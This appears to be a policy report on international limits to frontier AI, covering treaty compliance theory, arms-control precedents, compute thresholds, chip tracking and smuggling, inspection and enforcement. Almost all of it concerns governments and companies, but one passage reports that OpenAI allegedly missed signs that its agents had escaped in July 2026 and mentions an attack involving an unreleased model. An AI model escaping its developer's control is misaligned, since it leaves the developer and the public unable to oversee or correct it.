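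Chayes and Chayes usually attributed treaty breaches to ambiguous wording, a lack of means to comply, or the time that social and economic changes take. As an example of ambiguity, world trade rules banned import quotas, so American lawyers arranged for Japanese steelmakers to limit their own sales "voluntarily", and whether this broke the rules was open to argument. Incapacity matters most when a treaty governs private conduct. A government can stop its own nuclear tests by deciding to, but to cut sulphur dioxide it must control power stations and drivers. Companies do most frontier AI development, so even a government that intended to comply would need the kind of domestic regulator that many countries lack.

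If Chayes and Chayes are right, the remedies are clearer treaties, technical help, openness and ways of settling disputes. Punishment matters much less.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that states generally comply with treaties, but argued that they do so because most treaties require little that states would not have done anyway. They compared this to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes, when an orchestra that has stopped rehearsing can still make few mistakes if it switches to easier music. They defined a treaty's depth as the amount of change it demands, and argued that deeper treaties need stronger punishments.

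In one model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. If a treaty cuts tariffs by 5%, the threat of only two rounds of retaliation is enough to stop both countries from cheating. The largest cut that any threat can sustain is about 37%, and that requires the threat of endless retaliation. Larger cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the benefits of the treaty.

Downs and colleagues' real examples include SALT II, a US-Soviet treaty that would have let each side's nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%, and the rules on oil pollution by tankers. For more than two decades, tankers discharged several times the legal limit of oil. In 1978 governments switched to requiring special ballast tanks and let ports detain ships without a certificate. Detention cost an owner about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. The new rule was also much easier to check, so the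 case supports better detection as well as harsher punishment. Downs and colleagues also point to world trade rules and European integration, where enforcement grew stronger as cooperation deepened. That fits the theory, but it does not show that enforcement made the deeper agreements possible.

The 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles does not fit the theory well, because it made a deep cut with little provision for punishment. Downs and colleagues suggest that such treaties were less deep than they look, because the political system that had built the weapons was disappearing. But the two sides signed this one four years before the Soviet Union collapsed. A change of leadership and thorough inspections seem to have brought about the cut, which threats had failed to do.

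### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it at once and soon expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. The programme worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. It employed tens of thousands of people, according to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat.

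In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

Ambiguity explains little of the Soviet violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention allows work on pathogens for protective and other peaceful purposes, so the purpose of a small laboratory may be open to argument, but making a vaccine does not require tonnes of weaponised anthrax. Incapacity explains even less, because the Soviet government could have complied by stopping the programme. Chayes and Chayes wrote in 1993 that the alleged Soviet violations of arms control treaties were all open to argument,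 except for a radar station at Krasnoyarsk. That claim was already untenable, because Yeltsin had admitted to the biological weapons programme the year before.

Downs and colleagues explain the case better. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, so the convention required almost nothing new of the United States. It was a much deeper commitment for the Soviet Union, which had a programme to give up. The convention did not provide for inspections, and a country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In the game, *d* was low and the penalty for getting caught was small.

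Suspicion also played a part. Alibek later wrote that he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme of their own until he toured their former sites in December 1991 and found none. Some of the Soviet scientists thought they were keeping up with a rival, but it is impossible to know whether Soviet leaders would have stopped if inspectors had shown them in 1975 that there was no American programme.

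### North Korea and the non-proliferation treaty

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. Dai notes that the treaty's system provides for both routine and special inspections. The inspectors' samples soon showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. In 1993 the inspectors demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect.

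The United States responded much as Chayes and Chayes would have recommended. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two civilian reactors. The freeze lasted about eight years. The agreement collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium, and both sides complained of broken promises. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

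Better detection would not have solved this. The two-state game assumes that a government caught cheating is worse off than if it had been honest. If the government valued a bomb more than good relations, so that getting caught was still worth 3.5 to it, cheating would be the better choice at any value of *d*. Downs and colleagues would conclude that the punishment was too small. But years of severe sanctions after North Korea's first test did not persuade it to disarm, and a larger punishment might have meant war.

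North Korea also shows how a state can go from violating a treaty to leaving it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. If an AI treaty had a similar clause, a government that came to believe AI would decide the balance of power could easily invoke it.

Neither case is typical, since most members of both treaties appear to have complied. But many of those countries never wanted such weapons. A treaty limiting frontier AI would restrict something the United States and China are both pursuing as fast as they can, so the Soviet and North Korean cases are more relevant to it than the average compliance rate.

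### Staying outside AI rules lawfully

Governments write the rules on AI, so they can usually exempt themselves rather than break them. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. But if a defence company sells the same system to the police or a bank, the Act applies to that use.

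The Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, leaves out national defence and lets members exempt activities that protect their national security. EU member states had a legal reason to exclude these uses from the AI Act, because the EU treaties leave national security to them. Governments may have other laws on how their armies use AI, but full compliance with the convention or the Act would do little to slow a military race, because the exclusions cover the uses that Koonin expects to drive states to cheat.

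The EU has also postponed some duties that it had already adopted. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment to the Act took effect on July 27, 2026, and delayed the duties on "high-risk" systems. The duties for one group, which includes software for hiring and credit decisions, were due to start six days later, on August 2, 2026, but were moved to December 2, 2027. The duties for AI in products such as medical devices were delayed by a year, to August 2, 2028.

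Part of the explanation is the incapacity that Chayes and Chayes described. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late, and some member states had not set up their regulators. Pressure to make European companies more competitive also played a part, and its effect is hard to separate from that of incapacity. The amendment was only partly a retreat, since it added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material and left the general-purpose model rules in force. But a company that had delayed its preparations for August 2026 in the hope of a postponement benefited, and others may delay theirs in the same hope before December 2027.

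The American government has mostly avoided binding limits by not creating them. Koonin describes an executive order of June 2026 that sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to share models with federal evaluators. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licences or approval before release. President Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft, saying he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI. An order of December 2025 had also sought to override state AI laws. Abiri notes that, internationally, Washington has rejected a global pause and strict caps on frontier models because it expects authoritarian competitors to ignore them.

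The US government restricts AI when it sees a security reason to. It limits exports of advanced chips, and Dodge and Hochberg report that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as subject to export controls. Anthropic withdrew them from public release. The government evidently can restrict a frontier developer at short notice, but it has been much more willing to use that power to limit foreign access than to slow development at home.

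### The US-China dialogue

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was easy to promise because neither side had said it wanted a machine to make that decision.

After Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The United States said both sides had accepted the name, but China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Four days after the American announcement, the Associated Press reported that Trump had vowed never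 to "stifle" AI.

The September announcements set up talks and a means of communication but don't limit what either country may train. The closest Cold War precedent is the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, which Downs and colleagues consider valuable although it required little of either side. Governments have almost no reason to cheat on a hotline, because both sides want to avoid an accidental war. An incident channel could work for the same reason, even between governments that would never trust each other to stop training larger models.

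Chayes and Chayes point out that a loose agreement may also be the start of serious attention to a problem. But the pollution rules for tankers took more than two decades to become effective, which may be too long for AI.

The American and Chinese governments set November 2026 as the deadline for their next exchange. For the channel to be useful, they have to agree on what counts as an incident, which the EU and California have both struggled to define for their own companies. Each government would also have to report its failures to a rival that might exploit them.

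## Checking an international limit on AI development

An AI treaty can deter cheating only if each government is likely to notice in time that another is breaking it. Koonin thinks AI fails this test. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programmes are not making weapons, can visit enrichment plants, count uranium and sample the air for traces of nuclear activity. Iraq, North Korea and Libya all evaded it for a while, but its inspectors know what to look for. Koonin places biological weapons between nuclear weapons and AI, since a company that makes DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and a state planning an attack may vaccinate its own people first. He argues that AI gives inspectors nothing comparable, because anyone can buy the chips, the methods are in published papers, and a trained model is a file that takes seconds to copy.

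Several groups of researchers argue that training a frontier model is hard to hide, even though the trained model is easy to hide. Training takes thousands of specialised chips, which need a lot of electricity and come from very few factories.

### What an inspector could look for

Researchers measure the size of computing sites in H100-equivalents. The H100 is a common Nvidia AI chip that uses about as much electricity as an average American home. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long sites of different sizes would take to perform 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took to train. The threshold in the American state laws is 10²⁶ operations, which would take 100 times as long, and the table adds those times. The column on visibility mostly follows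 *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Could outsiders spot it? | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | Yes | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | With difficulty | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Hardly ever | 4 months | 32 years |
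| 16 | Under 0.1 MW | Hardly ever | 2 years | 200 years |

These times assume that the chips run efficiently throughout, so real projects would usually take longer.

Building a model above the American threshold would occupy 10,000 chips for about four months. Koonin's claim that "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice" to build capable AI may be true of small models, but not of one this large. A site with 10,000 chips fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with a row of cooling towers stands out on a satellite image.

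Koonin's most specific claim is that nobody can distinguish training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented chips from weather forecasting, but he gives no measurements to support it. (Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.) Meta trained a model of that size in 2024 on about 15 trillion fragments of text. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per fragment, so this training required about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or ten weeks on 1,000 H100 chips. A site with 1,000 of these chips is hard to identify from outside because its cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket, and satellites cannot show what the chips are calculating.

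Inspectors inside the building could learn much more. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one, so inspectors could recognise training from the network traffic, or make training impractical by slowing the connections. Traffic alone might not distinguish training from weather simulations, which also exchange a lot of data, but those simulations have traditionally used more precise arithmetic than AI training does. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors restrict the precision at which a machine works. Inspectors could also ask for the program and rerun part of it to see whether they get the same result. Researchers are still developing these methods, but Koonin's comparison is convincing only if inspectors are kept out of the building.

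His own recommendations have a related problem. He favours narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons, partly because he thinks they would be easier to verify. But someone could do this design work with an existing model on a handful of chips. He would put the check at the companies that make DNA, which can refuse a dangerous order whether or not AI helped to design it. An inspector looking at computers could check a ban on enormous training runs much more easily.

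### The treaty step by step

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks. Their draft treaty puts the United States and China in charge of a coalition that other countries would join. It also restricts some research, but most of it concerns chips. These are its main limits:

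- No training run may use more than 10²⁴ operations, and nobody may spend more than 10²³ on further training of a model that existed before the treaty.
- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who can examine the code and the data first.
- Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, has to keep them in a declared facility.

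The draft describes these numbers as best guesses. They are strict, since other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed set the ban at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations. The limit of 16 chips would not affect nearly all hobbyists, and someone who cheated while staying below it would need two years to reach the banned number of operations.

Under the proposed treaty, each government would first have 120 days to submit a register of the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in every cluster above the limit. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any of the chips. Officials would look for owners who had not come forward by comparing the register with manufacturers' sales records and interviewing people who build data centres. They are expected to locate sites above 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 within ten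 days and those above 100 within 100 days. The proposal allows two years to find the smallest clusters, but the treaty text requires them all to be registered within 120 days, so a government could miss the deadline without intending to cheat.

Inspectors would then monitor what the declared chips were doing. At first they would be in the building continuously, with tamper-proof cameras and instruments that measure power, heat and network traffic. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests a rough check on an operator's account by converting the electricity a site uses into an estimate of how many operations it performed. The operator would have to switch off any chips that the inspectors could not confirm were complying.

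New chips would be easier to track than old ones. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all the advanced processors. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and track it to a declared site. But China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too. The treaty would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor.

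Interviews and intelligence are meant to find what the registers leave out. American and Chinese officials could question AI researchers, who are few enough for this to be practical. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have around 5,000 technical staff. But a researcher's own government could supervise the interview, and someone working on a secret state project is unlikely to admit it in front of that state's officials. The whistleblower provisions look more useful because they offer asylum to informants and their families. Western governments learned the extent of the Soviet biological weapons programme from a scientist who defected.

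Each government would also use its own satellites and spies, and promise not to hide anything from the other's satellites. Credible information about a suspicious site could lead to a challenge inspection. The host country would have to grant access within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

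The draft's procedure for challenge inspections has a serious flaw. An inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first two members are the United States and China, and nothing in the text stops a member from blocking an inspection of its own territory. A government with something to hide would accept the suspicion that a veto raises in order to avoid discovery. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues cite as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's own executive council vote to stop it, and the accused country has no vote. Even this stronger rule has not worked particularly well, as no country has asked for a challenge inspection in more than 25 years under the convention.

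### What works today

| Task | Possible now | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Declare existing chips | Reporting laws, sales records | A reliable count of smuggled chips and small clusters |
| Monitor declared sites | Resident inspectors, cameras, switching chips off | Chips that securely report their own use |
| Tell training from other work | Slowing connections, rerunning samples, both at an early stage | Methods that a determined government cannot fool |
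| Track new chips | Inspectors at a few factories | Agreed procedures, and access in every country |
| Find undeclared sites | Satellites and intelligence for large sites | A dependable way to find sites of 1,000 chips or fewer |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible now, although it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It rates audits designed to defeat active deception, the most demanding kind, as not yet feasible. Chips that enforce the rules themselves would reduce the work. Scher and colleagues, relying on a 2024 estimate, think versions secure enough to use between rival states are two to five years away. A software update could add some tracking to existing chips, but an owner who wanted to hide them could decline to install it.

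At declared sites, better technology would mainly make the treaty less burdensome. Inspectors can already check that a machine is off, but if a hospital or bank uses thousands of chips freely, they can't yet reliably tell whether someone is training a forbidden model on them. Until they can, governments will have to station many resident inspectors or keep many chips idle, and either choice would make it harder to keep domestic support for the treaty.

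### Sites that nobody declares

Undeclared sites are a harder problem, because switching off the declared ones does not affect them. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would still leave around a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also does not establish where it is. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15% of the total, though it was not meant to be complete.

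The evidence on satellites comes largely from one experiment, in which the AI researcher Joshua Clymer built software to recognise data centres in images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten admit that this doesn't establish the smallest site anyone could find, since intelligence agencies may have better methods. Their figures also describe sites whose owners didn't try to hide them. They conclude that if a government did try, nobody could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although one near the top of that range would be hard to hide.

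A government has many ways to try to hide a data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate enough electricity for about 100,000 H100s, so a secret site might not need the public grid. Detecting an excavation may not help, because outsiders cannot easily tell an underground data centre from other underground construction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests borrowing an IAEA practice and checking the plans of new data centres for hidden rooms, but this only helps with buildings the inspectors know about.

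By the figures in the table, a hidden site with 10,000 chips could train a model above the American threshold in about four months. A treaty might therefore stop the open race but leave a government with one secret project that could still produce something dangerous. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the treaty, Scher (2025) worried that the United States and China might each set aside some chips before inspectors arrived and then recruit a few leading scientists. He listed small data centres among the weak points of his plan.

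AI chips usually last only a few years, so a hidden stock would wear out if every new chip went to a declared site. The danger from hidden chips would therefore be greatest in the treaty's first years, which is a reason to start the treaty before governments have built secret sites. However, better training methods would allow a hidden site to do more with the same chips.

### Inspectors inside the laboratories

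*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in August 2026, argues that a slowdown needs no new technology. A week earlier, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had asked the American government to support work on tools for slowing development. The commentary disagrees with people who think such tools have to come first. It proposes giving up on protecting secrets and letting American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's frontier companies, with permission to read messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. This is its answer to sceptics of a slowdown, who say that governments will refuse any monitoring that leaks secrets, and that China could fake the readings from devices that protect them.

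Inspectors with this much access could enforce rules that cannot be enforced by counting chips. They could limit how long AI agents work without supervision, or how much computing a company devotes to automated AI research. They could measure how much a model improves during the last stages of training and stop its release if the improvement is too large. AI companies already record their experiments in detail, partly to track how their chips are used, so inspectors would often need only a login to see those records.

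Full access doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a problem. OpenAI's security staff presumably had full access in July 2026, when the company allegedly missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. Foreign inspectors with less knowledge of the company's systems might do worse, although they might also do better because they would have no product to release and good reason to be suspicious.

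The commentary understates the risk to trade secrets. It argues that open access would change little because spies can already steal most of what AI companies know. But theft is slow and patchy compared with reading a rival's code every day, and the country with the better methods would give up more. The comparison with Cold War inspections is misleading on this point, because American and Soviet inspectors could count each other's warheads without learning how to build them.

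Hidden projects are a bigger gap, because inspecting known laboratories reveals little about unknown ones. To find them, the commentary relies on chipmakers' sales records, with satellite images and electricity data as a precaution, so the uncertainty about untraced chips applies here too. A slowdown could tolerate some hidden work better than a complete ban could, since the open laboratories would keep advancing and a small secret project would struggle to overtake them. The commentary makes a good case that inspectors could start work soon at known companies, but it offers much less on detecting a government that cheats elsewhere.

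### How the ozone treaty caught a violation

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, required countries to stop producing CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported that the gas was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, after 2012, and the most likely explanation was unreported production.

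In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes a year, or 40–60% of the global increase, to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using the gas. China's government stepped up inspections and action against illegal producers. Montzka's team later found that global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to around 52,000, close to the level before the increase. Much of what remains leaks from old foam and equipment.

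This case shows how a violation can end without sanctions or force. The offenders appear to have been companies breaking Chinese law, which helped because the government could stop them without abandoning a policy of its own. Complying also cost little, because substitutes for CFC-11 existed. In his 2025 talk, Scher put the CFC market at around $10 billion when countries agreed on the protocol and compared it with Nvidia's stock-market value of $4 trillion. The first figure is annual sales and the second is market value, so they aren't directly comparable, but a government would clearly have far more to lose by giving up advanced AI than by giving up CFCs.

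The detection itself is a less encouraging precedent. The gas mixes through the atmosphere, so a station on the other side of the world can pick up a factory's emissions. Training a model releases only heat, and an inspector has to be looking at the right building to notice it. Even for the gas, about five years passed between the rise in emissions and the first published evidence, and scientists could not trace all of the increase to a source. The ozone layer could recover after a delay that long, but a secret AI project might finish its work in months.

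### Smuggled chips

American export controls are a more direct test of whether governments can keep track of AI chips. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have broken the rules on a large scale. In December 2025, the Department of Justice announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people over an alleged scheme involving about $2.5 billion of servers.

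Prosecutions reveal only the smuggling schemes that investigators uncovered. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as their central figure. That many chips would supply fourteen sites of 10,000 each. Scher and colleagues think the total by late 2025 was probably between 100,000 and 1 million H100s. Neither estimate is official, and the ranges are wide enough to suggest that a treaty register of chips would be hard to fill in accurately.

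A treaty could be harder to evade than the American chip controls. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to its final building, which nobody did with the smuggled chips, and China, which never agreed to the American controls, would have promised to allow the inspections. But the smuggling does show that many traders will take the risk when the buyer is rich enough. If the Chinese government or any other decided to break the treaty, it would be a very rich buyer and could protect the traders from its own police.

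The controls also show how an enforcer's priorities can change. On the day the Department of Justice announced the Texas case, which included Nvidia's H200 chips, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China and the American government would take 25% of the proceeds. Smugglers were still guilty of breaking the rule in force at the time, but anyone considering a future violation could reasonably wonder how long the rule would last.

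### After a violation is found

Koopmanschap and Barten discuss detection but don't say what response would be enough to deter a government. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues sets out responses in detail. A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the Executive Council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, make the country surrender chips or call for sanctions. Before acting more forcefully, governments would normally try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

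As a last resort, the draft allows "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging a project through cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A government could act alone if it had credible evidence that somebody was trying to build superintelligence. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council would review the action afterwards.

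All these measures have been used before. The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme and lifted most of them after Iran accepted limits in 2015. The United States and Israel reportedly used the computer worm Stuxnet to destroy Iranian centrifuges. Both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iraq was bombed in 1998 after it refused to cooperate with weapons inspectors. In each case the target was much weaker than the countries acting against it and had no nuclear weapons.

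The treaty would be harder to enforce against its two leading members, the United States and China. Each can veto a Security Council resolution, and because the Executive Council decides by consensus, each could also block a finding against itself. The remaining option is for one government to act directly against the other. Broad sanctions would hurt whichever country imposed them, because the two economies depend on each other, and an air strike on a Chinese or American data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. A treaty promise not to retaliate would do little to restrain a country that had just been bombed. Either government might therefore do nothing if it caught the other cheating, and if the other expects this, it has less reason to fear being caught.

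The speed of training makes the problem worse. If a government expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 chips, a training run there could pass the draft treaty's limit in three hours and the American threshold in twelve days. The treaty's limit is far below the scale of today's leading models, which leaves some margin, but a coalition would use up much of it if it spent a week on diplomatic complaints. An attack after training had finished might also come too late, since someone could already have copied the model elsewhere.

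The other side could instead stop complying, as in the two-state game, which would be less dangerous. Threatening this takes no courage, because a government would want to resume its own training anyway, but the threat does little to deter a rival that thinks it can win the race.

Scher and colleagues suggest ways to make the response to a violation more automatic. American and Chinese officials could install switches that allow either country to shut down the other's chips, or chips could stop working unless several governments regularly renewed their licences. Nobody would have to order an air strike, but a rival could also use such a switch in an unrelated dispute. The secure hardware does not exist yet. Countries could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if their owner left the treaty. This would work with ordinary buildings and existing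 chips, but governments would have to trust the host, and it would not affect data centres they had kept secret at home.

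## Research that falls below or outside the rules

Inspectors with access to every data centre could still do nothing about research that breaks no rule. The current rules on frontier AI mostly do not cover four kinds of work.

| Work | Where the rules stop | Why they stop there |
|---|---|---|
| Training below a compute threshold | The main safety duties begin at 10²⁵ operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in California, New York and Illinois | Lawmakers wanted to spare smaller developers, and a developer can calculate its compute before training starts |
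| Exempt research | The EU exempts purely scientific models and most work before release; New York exempts academic research | Lawmakers wanted to protect scientific freedom and innovation |
| Theory and small experiments | No frontier law applies | There is no dangerous model yet, and nobody can tell which results will matter |
| Changes to open-weight models | Usually only the original developer has duties | Anyone can make changes cheaply and in private |

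### What lawmakers left out on purpose

The EU AI Act exempts AI models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development on any model until the developer puts it on the market or into service. According to its preamble, the law should support innovation, respect the freedom of science and leave research undisturbed. *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a guide by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the exemption for work before release does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

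The exemption makes sense for most research. A student's failed experiment harms nobody, and developers who had to satisfy a regulator before every training run would try fewer ideas. The exemption suits frontier models less well, because they can do harm before anyone sells them. For example, OpenAI did not intend to release the main model behind the Hugging Face attack.

It is unclear how the Act applies to a developer's own use of an unreleased model. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes the developer's own use, so a company arguably loses the exemption for pre-release work once its staff use the model in everyday business. But if they use it only to help design the next model, the company could claim that the model's sole purpose is scientific research. The Act does not define scientific research, so a court might have to decide whether commercial work on AI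 counts.

Theory and small experiments need no exemption, because the frontier laws regulate models, and a new method has no effect until someone trains a model with it. Small experiments can still be very important. *Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper by Google researchers, introduced the transformer, the design from which today's leading language models descend. Training the larger of the paper's two models took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a four-millionth of the American threshold. At the speeds assumed in the previous section, 16 H100 chips could repeat that training in about 25 minutes.

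### Scherer's four obstacles

Scherer, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, identified four features of AI research that make it hard to regulate in advance.

- It can be *discreet*, because it needs little visible infrastructure. Scherer thought that even McGinnis had overstated the resources required, since anyone with a modern computer could contribute from a dorm room or the lobby of a train station.
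- It can be *diffuse*, because the people working on one component may live far apart and belong to no common organisation. On a single day in April 2015, nine people changed scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library. Those who gave a location were in Switzerland, France, the United States and India.
- It can be *discrete*, because people can design separate components at different times without knowing how anyone will combine them.
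- It can be *opaque*, because outsiders may be unable to work out how a finished system functions. A car has about 30,000 parts, but mechanics understand how they fit together.

Scherer thought existing law could handle AI systems that are opaque or built from separately made components. Courts already divide the blame when several companies make a faulty car. To reduce opacity, lawmakers could require companies to publish their code, or limit the liability of those that do.

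Research by scattered people with little equipment was harder to deal with, but Scherer thought the most significant advances would probably come from organisations that regulators could easily find. Google had paid $500 million for the AI company DeepMind in 2014, and almost every other large technology company had its own AI projects. He expected these companies' money, staff and computing power to give them a considerable advantage.

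That prediction has held up well for frontier models. Scherer's prediction that many companies would move AI work abroad to escape intrusive rules has held up less well, because he assumed that the infrastructure would stay cheap and small. A company can't easily move a data centre with 100,000 chips, and New York's law would still apply to a company that moved but kept its New York customers.

But Scherer's case for regulation depends on large companies keeping their advantage. He wrote that this advantage would be particularly significant if computing power turned out to be crucial. Computing power has proved crucial, but the amount needed for any given capability keeps falling.

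### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Researchers call the improvement in methods *algorithmic progress*, and measure it by how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same capability. If methods improve by a factor *g* a year, a capability that needs *C* operations now will need

*C* / *g*ᵗ

after *t* years. The requirement falls tenfold in log 10 / log *g* years.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the best-known estimate of *g*, about 3, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.8 to 5. The estimate is based on language models released between 2012 and 2023. Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed about 4 in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

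Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated about 6 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. To see how much compute alone improves a model, they compared small and large models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because the methods stayed the same within a generation. They then attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods. The result depends heavily on which Llama generation is used. The first two give 5 and 4, while Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

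The highest of these estimates comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It tracks the least compute anyone had used to reach each level of capability, among models from 2023 to 2025. That compute fell by a factor of 60 per year on a weighted average of the trends and 16 on the median. The paper forecasts a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

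At the other end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found about 1.6 with the data and model size held fixed. That figure leaves out better training data, which may be responsible for much of the progress. Epoch AI's 2026 review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, but calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

The table applies these estimates to a capability that takes 10²⁷ operations today, a round number chosen for illustration. California's threshold is a tenth of that, and the EU's is a hundredth.

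| Estimate | Gain per year | Tenfold fall, to California's 10²⁶ | Hundredfold fall, to the EU's 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, data and model size fixed | 1.6× | 4.9 years | 9.8 years |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 1 year | 2 years |
| MIRI, highest figure | 60× | 7 months | 13 months |

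The estimates disagree about the speed, but all except the lowest would take the capability below both thresholds within about four years. This has already happened on a smaller scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which came close to the frontier despite its Chinese developer's limited hardware. Training it took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, well below both the European and American thresholds.

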